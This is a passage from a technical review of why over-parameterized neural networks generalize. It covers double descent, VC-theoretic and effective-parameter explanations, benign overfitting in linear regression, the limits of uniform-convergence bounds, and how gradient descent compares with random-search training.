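In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the networks that practitioners used. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet-18s of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 categories), usually for up to 4,000 passes through the data. They also trained transformers to translate between languages. In many runs they gave 5% to 20% of the training images a wrong label.

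With wrong labels, test error peaked at about the width where the network could just fit the training set. Without them, the CIFAR-10 ResNets showed only a plateau there, while networks on CIFAR-100 and the translation models still showed a peak. Wrong labels, more training images and altered copies of the images all made the data harder to fit and moved the peak towards larger networks.

To describe these shifts, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, a training error of at most ε, which they set at 0.1. This number depends on the labels and the training time as well as the network. They proposed that increasing the effective complexity reduces test error when it is well below or well above n, the number of training examples, and that the procedure behaves unusually when the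 two are close.

Longer training raises the effective complexity, so the test error of a large network could fall, rise and fall again during a single run. More data can also hurt. Translation models of certain sizes did worse when trained on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000, because the larger set moved the peak in test error onto those sizes.

The proposal is hard to refute as it stands because it makes no prediction near the peak, and nobody has a rule for how wide that region is. The proposal's practical importance is also limited. Nakkiran and colleagues found that stopping training at the best moment usually removed the peak, though it remained for ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 without wrong labels. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that the pattern generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers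 improve with size.

Later experiments have mostly reproduced the second descent. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports double descent in networks that learned modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock) from partly wrong answers. The double descent appeared with several activation functions and optimisers, and stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger networks. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) varied the width of networks with one hidden layer on 100 to 60,000 MNIST images and found only the second descent. Its explanation is that networks with ten or fewer hidden neurons already fitted every training set. That is plausible for 100 images but surprising for 60,000, since a network with ten hidden neurons has only about 8,000 parameters and normally misclassifies several per cent of the full training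 set.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, tested whether fitting wrong labels harms networks late in training. Their training set had 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 cars, and each car had a random "cat" or "dog" label. They tracked the error on new cats and dogs while the networks gradually memorised the cars. In small or shallow networks the error eventually rose, as Wang and colleagues would have expected. The larger and deeper convolutional networks did best after they had memorised every car, and stopping early did not visibly help. Results were much the same when cats and dogs, instead of cars, had the random labels.

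### A reply from VC theory

Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, argue that Vapnik's theory can account for the whole curve if the VC dimension is not confused with the number of parameters. They start from his bound for small error rates. With no training errors, and with constants they chose, it becomes

test error ≤ (3h/n) · (ln(n/h) + 1)

For a machine that fits only its output weights w on N features, with the feature vectors scaled to lie in a ball of radius 1, they use

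h ≤ min(‖w‖², N) + 1

With few features, N is the smaller of the two, so h grows with the network. Past the threshold, the bound depends on ‖w‖² instead, which falls as more features allow a fit with smaller weights. The bound rises and then falls. In Vapnik's terms, the first descent comes from lowering training error, and the second from lowering capacity while training error stays at zero.

The formula was tested on 800 MNIST images of the digits 5 and 8. With 2,000 random features, ‖w‖² was 3.3 and the test error was 3.7%. The formula gives an upper bound of about 10%, which is loose but useful. Setting h to the number of features, N, would give a vacuous bound, because there are more features than images. The same reasoning applies to the random-label experiment, since fitting random labels requires larger weights, which raise h.

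The account has several gaps. The theory's worst-case constants are 4 and 2, but Lee and Cherkassky used 3 and 1 because those values worked well on several data sets. The worst-case values raise the result from 10% to about 15%. If both constants are 1, the formula underestimates the error on noisy labels, so it is no longer an upper bound. Lee and Cherkassky also measure ‖w‖² after training. Their formula for h is open to an objection Burges raised about support vector machines, that it strictly applies only to a modified classifier.

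For networks that train every layer, they assume that the squared size of the output weights can stand in for h, but only when the network is wide and the data are clean. Their theory explains why a fit with small weights should predict well, but not why training a deep network would find one. Their least-squares method finds one because it is designed to pick the smallest weights.

Lee and Cherkassky's disagreement with Zhang and colleagues is partly about terminology. Zhang and colleagues use the VC dimension of all the functions the network can compute, while Lee and Cherkassky include only functions with weights as small as those training finds. This amounts to ordering classes of functions by weight size, as Vapnik had proposed. Lee and Cherkassky concede that their large machines did worse on noisy labels than the best small ones.

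### Counting parameters differently

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar replied differently in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. They re-examined the experiments by Belkin and colleagues that did not use trained neural networks, and found that each double descent curve combined two ways of adding parameters.

The clearest case is the decision tree, which sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, by a series of yes-or-no questions. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree until it fitted the training data. That tree could grow no further, so they averaged increasing numbers of full-sized trees. Test error followed a U or L shape as leaves increased, and only fell as trees were added. The peak in test error appeared where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

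A similar switch occurs in linear regression when the number of features N passes the number of examples n. Beyond that point, the solution with the smallest weights equals an ordinary least-squares fit on n combinations of the features, chosen without using the labels. Extra features therefore add no fitted dimensions and only improve the n combinations. By alternating between adding fitted dimensions and adding features that only improve the combinations, Curth and colleagues produced curves with several peaks where they chose.

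They then proposed a better count of parameters. All these methods predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels. A method's effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the inputs of interest. A machine that gives every input the average of all n labels has n weights of 1/n, so it uses 1 effective parameter. A machine that copies the label of the nearest example uses n. When the count was computed on new inputs and error was plotted against it, the double-descent curves became U-shaped.

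Part of that result is built into the measure. If the training labels contain independent noise, the variance that noise causes in a prediction is the noise variance times the sum of the squared weights. The effective number of parameters is therefore proportional to one of the two parts of the test error, which makes it less surprising that the error follows it. Computing the count also requires the new inputs, though not their labels, so nobody could use it to bound the error before seeing those inputs.

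The study did not cover neural networks with all weights trained, which have no obvious switch. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extended the count to them by approximating each training step. On CIFAR-10, the effective number of parameters measured on the training images kept rising as networks grew, but the number measured on the test images fell past the threshold. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) uses effective dimensionality, roughly the number of parameter directions that the training data determine. This measure needs no test inputs, and it closely followed test performance among networks with almost no training error. These results support the view that parameter count is a poor measure of capacity, but they do not explain why larger networks end up with lower effective counts.

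### Where large models overfit harmfully

Large networks can still overfit. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that nearly all theoretical results on neural networks fitting noise harmlessly require inputs with many more dimensions than there are examples. It studies inputs of fixed dimension, where fitting the noise can do lasting harm. MNIST images have 784 dimensions, so the favourable results barely cover even Zhao's 600 training images. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) found that when transformers learned from partly wrong labels, whether overfitting was harmful depended on the signal-to-noise ratio and the number of examples.

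The clearest harmful case is the diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Training adds random noise to real images and teaches the network to predict the noise. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on 512 to 8,192 small photographs of faces, with m fixed noisy copies of each. The networks had from about 29,000 to 240 million parameters.

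The test loss showed a double descent, but it peaked at much larger network sizes than usual because the network had to fit n × m noisy images rather than n. In practice m is usually around 2,000, so networks are too small to reach the peak. The loss began to rise at a much smaller size, when the number of parameters was comparable to n, and after the peak it settled at a value above its first minimum.

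For a finite set of photographs, the function that best removes noise from copies of them leads back to the same photographs. Larger networks came closer to this function, so they reproduced their training images. Urfin and colleagues found that stopping training early prevented this, and that the large networks then outperformed unregularised networks of any size.

This case also matters for design-risk minimisation. The largest networks approach a function that depends only on the training photographs, so networks trained from different random starts should become more alike as they get closer to it. Selecting networks for agreement between runs would then favour those that copy their training data.

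## Solvable models of machines that fit their data exactly

Only some large networks predict well after fitting every training example. Experiments can show when this happens, but linear regression is simple enough for the error to be calculated. The calculations reproduce double descent and give conditions under which fitting the noise does almost no harm. They also show that the usual method of proof behind structural-risk minimisation (SRM) fails for some machines that predict well.

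### The smallest weights that fit

Suppose each example has p numerical features x and an output y = β·x + noise, where β is a list of p unknown weights and the noise has variance s². The machine predicts w·x and learns w from n examples. If p is larger than n, infinitely many choices of w generally fit all the outputs exactly. Of these, the minimum-norm solution has the smallest sum of squared weights.

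A linear model can exactly fit a single example with features (1, 2) and output 5 using weights (1, 2) or (5, 0). The sums of the squared weights are 5 and 25, and 5 is the smallest possible for an exact fit. On a new input (2, 1), the two fits predict 4 and 10.

With n examples, let X be the table whose rows are the training inputs. The minimum-norm solution is then

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Every other exact fit adds something at right angles to all of those inputs, which makes w longer without changing any training prediction.

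Gradient descent finds this solution with no penalty on the weights, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) recall in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. This is a simple case of implicit bias. Each step adds a combination of training inputs to w, so if w starts at zero, it remains such a combination, and only one such combination fits the data.

### The error on either side of the threshold

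Hastie and colleagues calculated the error when n and p are both large and their ratio g = p/n is fixed. In the simplest case, the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Write r² for the sum of the squared true weights, and call the true risk minus the unavoidable noise s² the excess risk. The excess risk approaches

s²·g/(1 − g) for g < 1

r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) for g > 1

Below the threshold, all the error comes from noise in the training outputs, and it grows without limit as g approaches 1. Above the threshold, the fit also misses a share 1 − 1/g of the signal, because the n training inputs span only n of the p directions. The error from noise falls as g grows, because with more features, smaller weights can reproduce the same noise.

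The second column of the table gives the excess risk for r² = 1 and s² = 0.1. A machine that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 1.

| g = p/n | All relevant features in the model | Some relevant features missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 4.72 |
| 1.1 | 1.09 | 4.68 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The peak at g = 1 appears, but the larger model does not beat the small one. The lowest excess risk beyond the threshold is 0.53, at g of about 1.5, compared with 0.10 at g = 0.5. However, the values in the second column come from different problems. The signal is spread over all p features, so a larger p means more unknown weights to learn from the same n examples. Adding features to a model normally leaves the problem unchanged.

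Hastie and colleagues therefore also studied a machine that uses only some of the relevant features. The missing ones act as extra noise. If they carry an amount m of the signal, the excess risk above the threshold is (r² − m)(1 − 1/g) + (s² + m)/(g − 1) + m. The third column of the table assumes that m shrinks as (1 + g)^−1.5 when features are added. The lowest error is now beyond the threshold, at g of about 3, but it is only modestly lower than that of the best small model, and the error rises again for larger g.

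In another of their models, a few hidden variables determine the output, and each feature is a noisy measurement of those variables, so every added feature gives more information about them. For natural choices of the settings, the error falls with every increase in model size beyond the threshold and is lowest for an infinitely large model.

Exact fitting is not always the best choice, even for a large model. With uncorrelated features, ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, always has a lower error than the exact fit if the penalty is well chosen. In the hidden-variable model, the best penalty shrinks to zero as the model becomes very large.

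These formulas can also test design-risk minimisation (DRM). Gradient descent never changes the part of the starting weights that lies at right angles to the training inputs, so each run from random weights keeps its own. When the squared starting weights add up to t², the squared design risk with uncorrelated features is t²(1 − 1/g). This is smallest at g = 1, where only one set of weights fits the data. Among models that fit the data, the one at g = 1 therefore has the lowest design risk but the highest true risk.

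Zhao's digit networks behaved differently, and their accuracies varied less with 3,000 hidden neurons than with 1,000. Zhao also limits the final weights, which this model does not. Still, the model shows that runs can agree because the data alone determine the result.

### When fitting the noise does no harm

Any exact fit to noisy data has some unavoidable excess risk. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) considers the best possible exact fit, chosen with full knowledge of how the features vary. With Gaussian data, its expected true risk is s²(p − 1)/(p − 1 − n). The excess is about s² when p = 2n and about 0.11s² when p = 10n, so it can be small only if there are many more features than examples. But if the features are uncorrelated, the fit also loses most of the signal when p is large.

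Features of unequal strength avoid this problem. Zhou and colleagues use a model with a few useful features of variance 1 and D "junk" features, which are weak and unrelated to the output. Let V be the total variance of the junk features. The model can fit the noise ε in one training output by adding ε/V times that example's junk features to the weights, which changes the prediction for that example by about ε. The junk features of different examples are nearly at right angles when D is large, so the other training predictions hardly change. The prediction for a new input typically changes by about ε/√D, and fitting the noise in all n examples adds about s²·n/D to the squared error, where s² is the noise variance.

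Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and a million junk features with a total variance of 30. Absorbing the noise then adds about 0.001s² to the excess risk. Zhou and colleagues show that with very many junk features, the minimum-norm fit treats the useful features exactly as ridge regression with penalty V would. Here the penalty shrinks the useful weights by about 3%. With r² = 1 and s² = 0.1, the total excess risk is about 0.002, compared with 0.999 for a million uncorrelated features of equal variance.

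In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) found the general condition for this harmless kind of overfitting. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along its independent directions, from strongest to weakest. Two quantities measure how many directions remain after the first k:

rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

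If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both quantities equal the number of directions. If a few dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a certain constant times n. Up to constant factors, the excess risk due to noise is

s²(k*/n + n/R_k*)

The first term is the usual error from estimating the k* strong directions, and the second is the error from fitting noise with the weak ones. In the junk-feature example, k* is 10 and R_k* is a million, so the sum is 0.011s². Overfitting is benign if both terms tend to zero as the data grow and the total variance, divided by the largest variance λ₁, is small compared with n, which keeps the fit from losing the signal.

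The condition can fail because there are too few weak directions. The noise then adds a fixed fraction of s² to the risk however much data there is, as happens with uncorrelated features when p is a fixed multiple of n. The condition can also fail because the weak directions have too much total variance, in which case the fit uses them to explain the signal. In the example, raising V from 30 to 1,000 would halve the useful weights and add about 0.25r² to the risk.

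The variances can also fall too quickly. If λₖ = 1/k², the sum of the variances after the first k is about 1/k, so rₖ is about k. Then k* grows in proportion to n, so k*/n does not shrink. For a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, Bartlett and colleagues found that a power law works only if λₖ falls slightly faster than 1/k, by a logarithmic factor, as in 1/(k·ln²(k + 1)).

Overfitting can be benign under many more patterns of variance when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n. Even if the original variances fall exponentially, adding a little independent noise to every feature makes overfitting benign, as long as the total added variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the more typical case.

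### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot explain

SRM relies on uniform convergence, meaning guarantees that hold for every function in a class at once. Belkin calls these "what you see is what you get" bounds because they require the true risk to be close to the training error. A machine that fits noisy outputs exactly has zero training error but a true risk of at least s², so the bound has to allow a gap of s² and still be precise enough to show that the machine is close to the best possible. Zhou and colleagues point out that an existing theorem of a suitable form has a factor of 200,000·log³(n).

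Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that loose constants are not the only problem. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST sets of different sizes, updating the weights after every image. Test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, but two well-known bounds that depend on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the test error to about 37% of its previous value and make the bounds at least 4.8 times as large. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values when there were more examples. Larger batches gave better results.

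They then constructed a linear classifier for which every standard bound fails. Each input has a small signal part, 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector with squared length 1/n. The rest of the input is Gaussian noise in D dimensions, with a total variance of 32. The weights start at zero, and a single gradient step adds y times each training input to them.

For n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, we multiply each output by the correct label, so that a positive result means a correct answer.

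- On a new input, the signal contributes 4. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier is wrong about 0.004% of the time.
- On a training input, the signal contributes 4 and the input's own noise contributes about 32. The classifier gets every training example right.
- On a training input with its noise part reversed in sign, the signal still contributes 4, but the noise contributes about −32. The classifier gets every such example wrong.

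Uniform convergence fails here because Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the data set with reversed noise is as likely to occur as the original. A bound that holds with probability 1 − η can exclude a fraction η of all possible training sets, but the excluded sets must be the same for every classifier. If η is at most 1/4, at least half of all training sets remain along with their reversed versions. The bound must therefore hold for a classifier trained on one of these sets and tested on its reversed version, where its error is 100% although its true risk is close to zero, so the bound is at least nearly 1.

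The argument restricts the class to the classifiers that training produces, all of which have a tiny true risk, so a better description of the implicit bias would not help. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. Yet when they moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified all the moved points.

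The failure matters less because the bad cases are harmless, with high training error and low true risk. The theorem applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training error and true risk in either direction. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing proof techniques are effectively two-sided, and they extend the argument to PAC-Bayesian bounds, which include McAllester's theorem. They do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) similarly shows that, for the minimum-norm fit, bounds of a common type must sometimes be very loose.

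### Bounds that work again

Zhou and colleagues found the same failure in the junk-feature model. Among all weight vectors no longer than the minimum-norm solution, the largest gap between true and empirical risk grows without limit as n increases. Restricting the class to the solutions that training produces still leaves a gap of at least 3s². This is easy to see when there are no useful features. Reversing the sign of the junk features makes the machine predict −y instead of y, so its average squared error on the altered data is 4s², while its true risk is s².

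They then restricted the class to weights that fit the training set exactly. This removes the reversed data sets, because the machine does not fit them. Among exact fits whose weights are at most α times as long as the minimum, the highest true risk tends to α²s². Weights 10% longer than the minimum thus have a true risk of at most 1.21s², compared with s² for the best possible predictor. In this model, short weights and an exact fit together guarantee a low error, though neither is enough alone.

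Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved a similar bound for linear regression with any Gaussian features. For large samples, every exact fit whose squared weights add up to at most B² has a true risk of at most about

B²·V/n

where V is the total variance of the weak directions. In the earlier example with 1,000 examples, the squared weights of the minimum-norm fit add up to about 4.3, so the bound is 4.3 × 30/1,000, or 0.13. The true risk is about 0.102, and always predicting zero would give 1.1. The calculation leaves out correction factors with large constants, so the theorem does not strictly guarantee 0.13 at this sample size. The bound is nevertheless tight enough, as n grows, to recover the benign overfitting result of Bartlett and colleagues.

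This is close to ordering classes by weight size, as Vapnik proposed, except that the class also depends on the training data. It supports the view that weight size is a useful measure of capacity for exact fits. Koehler and colleagues prove the result only for Gaussian data, though they know of no reason it should not hold more widely.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) replaces the trained machine with a similar one that depends less on the details of the data. It applies uniform convergence to the replacement and separately bounds the difference between the two machines. In linear regression, the replacement is the minimum-norm fit to the same data with the noise removed from the outputs.

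Their second example classifies every bit string correctly except those that are the exact opposite of a training string. It almost never makes a mistake, yet uniform convergence fails for it just as it does for the linear classifier. The replacement classifier uses the training strings with their first k bits redrawn at random. With 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, redrawing 20 bits is enough to bound the expected gap by 1.4%. The method divides the explanation into a part that uniform convergence covers and a part that needs another argument. Unlike the bound of Koehler and colleagues, it therefore does not show that short weights are the reason for good predictions.

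### From fixed features to trained networks

In the linear models above, the features are fixed and training only sets their weights. A network also learns its features. Zhao's 2017 networks are at the opposite extreme from the linear model, because their output weights stay fixed and training changes only the hidden layer.

The theory applies approximately to some very wide networks. If training barely changes the weights, the network's output is nearly a linear function of those changes, and the features are the slopes of the output with respect to each weight at the random start. Hastie and colleagues stress that this holds only in this "lazy" regime, and that learning the features could change the results significantly. Bartlett and colleagues add that their theorem does not strictly cover even this case, because it requires the features to be mixtures of independent components, which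 these are not. The models also use squared error, whereas a classifier only has to give the correct class the largest output.

Recent work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) proves that overfitting can be benign for exact fits that minimise measures of weight size other than the sum of squares, and for data that need not be Gaussian. The first extension matters for training methods that do not favour the smallest sum of squares. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) studies networks whose hidden weights stay random, and notes that predictions for networks of finite size remain elusive. It also cites a result that one large gradient step on the hidden weights lets such a network outperform every linear function of the inputs, so even a little feature learning can take a network beyond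 the linear theory.

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) analyse how a two-layer network trained by gradient descent learns the few directions of a high-dimensional input on which the output depends. They derive a threshold ratio of examples to input dimensions at which the network begins to learn these directions. Gradient descent first learns the directions in which the loss is steep. Once the slope becomes small, the network moves along directions in which the loss curves downwards. The number of hidden neurons stays fixed as the data grow, so the result does not cover networks that widen with the data.

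*Understanding Generalization in Transformers* studies benign and harmful overfitting in two-layer transformers. In the benign case the network learns the signal after an initial phase and then converges, while in the harmful case it learns the noise and diverges.

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* cites a result that overfitting is benign in two-layer networks when the input dimension is at least of order n²·log n, where n is the number of training examples. For Zhao's 600 digits, that would be about 2 million dimensions, ignoring constants, which is far more than the images have. In one dimension, the same networks do worse than the best possible predictor, but not catastrophically. The high-dimensional condition is sufficient, but a milder one may be enough.

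*Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that overfitting cannot be benign for image generators in most practical settings. This agrees with the experiments in which large diffusion models copied their training photographs.

Other researchers avoid uniform convergence. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a growing body of work that uses algorithmic stability, the family of measures that includes uniform stability. Nagarajan and Kolter had also suggested this approach. These proofs depend on the training method, and most concern gradient descent.

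The linear theory depends on the training method too. Gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution because each of its steps is a combination of training inputs. Accept-or-reject search changes one weight at a time, and such a change generally isn't a combination of training inputs. It can therefore add length to the weights in directions that the training data do not constrain. In the junk-feature model, the guaranteed error grows with the square of that length.

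## Experiments and theorems on whether the search method matters

In a linear model, gradient descent ends at the minimum-norm fit, while accept-or-reject search need not. How much such differences matter in a neural network depends on how many of the weight settings that fit the training data also predict well on new data. If nearly all of them do, any search method that fits the data will work, and the good predictions are due to the architecture and the allowed range of weights. If few do, yet trained networks still predict well, the search method must favour those few.

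### How accepted random steps follow the gradient

Zhao's accept-or-reject search is a special case of the Metropolis rule, which physicists use to simulate molecules. The rule proposes a random change and computes its effect on the loss, Δ. It accepts every change that lowers the loss, and accepts a change that raises it with probability exp(−βΔ). A small β corresponds to a high temperature, at which the search accepts many changes that raise the loss. Zhao uses infinite β, or zero temperature, at which the search accepts none of them.

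Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, worked out the average motion when the search changes all parameters at once. Write gᵢ for the slope of the loss with respect to parameter i, and εᵢ for the proposed change, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². For tiny changes, Δ is about ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + …

At finite β, the rule accepts an uphill change with probability of about 1 − βΔ. The average movement of parameter i is therefore the average of εᵢ, which is zero, minus β times the average of εᵢΔ over the uphill proposals. Reversing the sign of every εⱼ turns an uphill proposal into a downhill one but leaves the product εᵢΔ the same, so the uphill proposals account for exactly half of its overall average. That overall average is σ²gᵢ, because the different changes are independent. Hence

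average change in parameter i = −(βσ²/2) · gᵢ

This is gradient descent with step size βσ²/2, plus random motion.

The approximation fails at zero temperature, where βΔ is never small. Here the rule accepts a proposal only if it points downhill. The parts of ε at right angles to the gradient have no effect on acceptance, so they average to zero. The part along the gradient is a Gaussian number, and the rule keeps only its negative values, which contribute −σ/√(2π), or about −0.4σ, on average. Hence

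average change in parameter i = −(σ/√(2π)) · gᵢ/|g|

where |g| is the length of the gradient. The direction is the same as in gradient descent, but the speed does not depend on how steep the loss is.

Zhao's search changes one parameter at a time. The gradient then has a single entry, and gᵢ/|gᵢ| is +1 or −1. In the 2026 version, Zhao draws the change evenly from −δ to δ. The rule rejects half of the proposals, and the accepted ones have an average size of δ/2, so

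average change in parameter i = −(δ/4) · sign(gᵢ)

for each trial on that parameter.

The sign rule can reach a different solution from gradient descent. The linear model's single training example has features (1, 2) and output 5. If both weights start at zero, the slopes are in the ratio 1 to 2, so gradient descent changes the second weight twice as much as the first and stops at the minimum-norm weights (1, 2). The sign rule changes both weights equally and stops at (1.67, 1.67). On a new input (2, 1), the first fit predicts 4 and the second predicts 5. The all-parameter search at zero temperature agrees with gradient descent here, as long as its steps are tiny.

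The two methods also differ for a parameter with no effect on the training loss, such as a weight attached to a pixel that is 0 in every training image. Gradient descent never moves this weight. Accept-or-reject search accepts every change to it because the loss doesn't rise, so the weight changes randomly within its allowed range. An image with ink at that pixel will then get a random contribution from this weight. Zhao's limits on weight size keep this contribution small.

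These formulas hold only for small steps, but Whitelam and colleagues found that the correspondence persisted at practical step sizes in simulations of shallow and deep networks. *RSO* (2020) trained a deep network with a rule close to Zhao's, testing each change to a weight on a small batch of examples, and needed only a few trials per weight. Such results cannot show that following the slope is unimportant, because the search does so on average.

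### Guess-and-check

A network can be trained without gradient descent by drawing complete sets of weights at random and keeping the first that classifies every training example correctly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) called this guess-and-check in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. If networks found this way predict well on new data, the reason must lie in the architecture and the range from which the weights are drawn. The paper proposed the volume hypothesis, that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict well take up far more volume than those that predict badly.

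The experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters. Each task was to tell apart two classes from MNIST or from the CIFAR-10 photographs, with between 2 and 32 training images, and every weight came from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. The training sets were tiny because random search would need too many tries to fit larger ones. Labelling by coin toss gets all 16 images right about once in 65,000 tries, and all 32 right about once in 4 billion. For 600 images in ten classes, as in Zhao's experiments, random labelling would succeed once in 10⁶⁰⁰ tries.

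In a network of rectified linear units without biases, doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the outputs but doesn't change the predicted labels. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up the weights can make the loss arbitrarily small. For their comparison with stochastic gradient descent, Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled each layer to a standard size before calculating the loss, and compared only networks whose rescaled losses fell in the same narrow range.

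Within each loss range, guess-and-check and gradient descent had similar test accuracy, and guess-and-check did much better than linear models. Networks with lower loss predicted better, even though every network had perfect training accuracy. In slides on the work, Chiang and colleagues add that without this grouping gradient descent "would perform much much better", because most guessed networks have a high loss. The grouping is a serious limitation because comparing the two methods at equal loss removes any advantage that gradient descent gains by finding low-loss solutions.

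For larger training sets they replaced guessing with two step-by-step searches, one of which changes a single weight at a time, and again found accuracy similar to that of gradient descent. They note that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis. Like Zhao's search, a search of this kind is influenced by the slope. The same reservation applies to an experiment in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, which trained a 13-layer image network with eleven gradient methods and two others. All thirteen versions predicted far better than a linear model.

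*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compared the volumes around ordinary solutions with those around "poisoned" ones, which were deliberately trained to fit the training data but generalise extremely badly. The volumes around the poisoned solutions were much smaller. Such differences can be enormous, because a region twice as wide in each of N directions has 2ᴺ times the volume. This helps explain why training does not end at a network that fits its 600 digits and misclassifies everything else. However, the comparison does not rank the solutions that ordinary training might plausibly reach, and many small regions could together have more volume than a large one.

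### A better starting point for gradient descent

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that Chiang and colleagues had put gradient descent at a disadvantage by starting it with weights between −1 and 1, which are too large. Weights that large produce such large outputs that the loss is almost zero as soon as the labels are right. The gradients then vanish, and training effectively stops with some images barely on the correct side of the boundary.

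Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, gradient descent rose to 96.3%. Guess-and-check stayed at 82.8%, since scaling the weights does not change the labels a network predicts. It made between four and five times as many mistakes as gradient descent with the smaller weights, but its accuracy was still about 70% of the way from chance (50%) to that of gradient descent.

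They also started gradient descent from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted all the training images, yet further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. This is good evidence that, with so few images, a typical network that fits them has lower test accuracy than the ones gradient descent reaches.

Peleg and Hein next varied the size of the network, using LeNets, fully connected networks and small residual networks on up to 32 images. As width increased, networks trained by gradient descent predicted better and kept the training images further from the decision boundary. The results of guess-and-check hardly changed, and neither did the probability that a random network fits the data. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from gradient descent.

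Chiang and colleagues found that wider networks chosen by random guessing do better, but only when compared at equal rescaled loss. Peleg and Hein reproduced this, then rescaled the outputs by the steepest slope they measured on the data instead of by the size of the weights. At equal loss on this new scale, wider networks did worse. Because the conclusion depended on the choice of scale, Peleg and Hein rely on the average accuracy of all networks that fit the training data, which involves no scale.

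Adding depth made guess-and-check perform worse in every case and gradient descent perform the same or worse. Because the two methods behaved similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute the effect to the architecture. They do not claim that depth hurts in general, since deep networks often do well with plenty of data, and 32 images is very few.

### From 30 to 600 images

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied random networks that fit the training data without having to draw networks at random until one happened to fit. They used networks in which each weight is +1 or −1, so that the number of possible networks is finite. They then used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate g(A, Q), the number of these networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

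1. Start with the same guess for every g(A, Q).
2. Flip a few weights at random and calculate the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by a fixed factor, which makes the search less likely to return there.
5. When the search has visited all combinations about equally often, reduce the factor and continue.

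The search favours rare combinations of training and test accuracy over common ones, and it visits them all about equally often only when g, its estimate of how common each combination is, is roughly right. Among networks with perfect training accuracy, guess-and-check would almost always produce the test accuracy with the largest g. The longest runs took 645 hours.

The table gives results for the smallest of the three networks, which has about 76,000 weights. The networks trained by gradient methods also had two-valued weights. Full-batch descent uses all the training images at each step, and mini-batch descent uses a tenth to a sixth of them.

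| Data and number of training images | Typical random fit | Full-batch gradient descent | Mini-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
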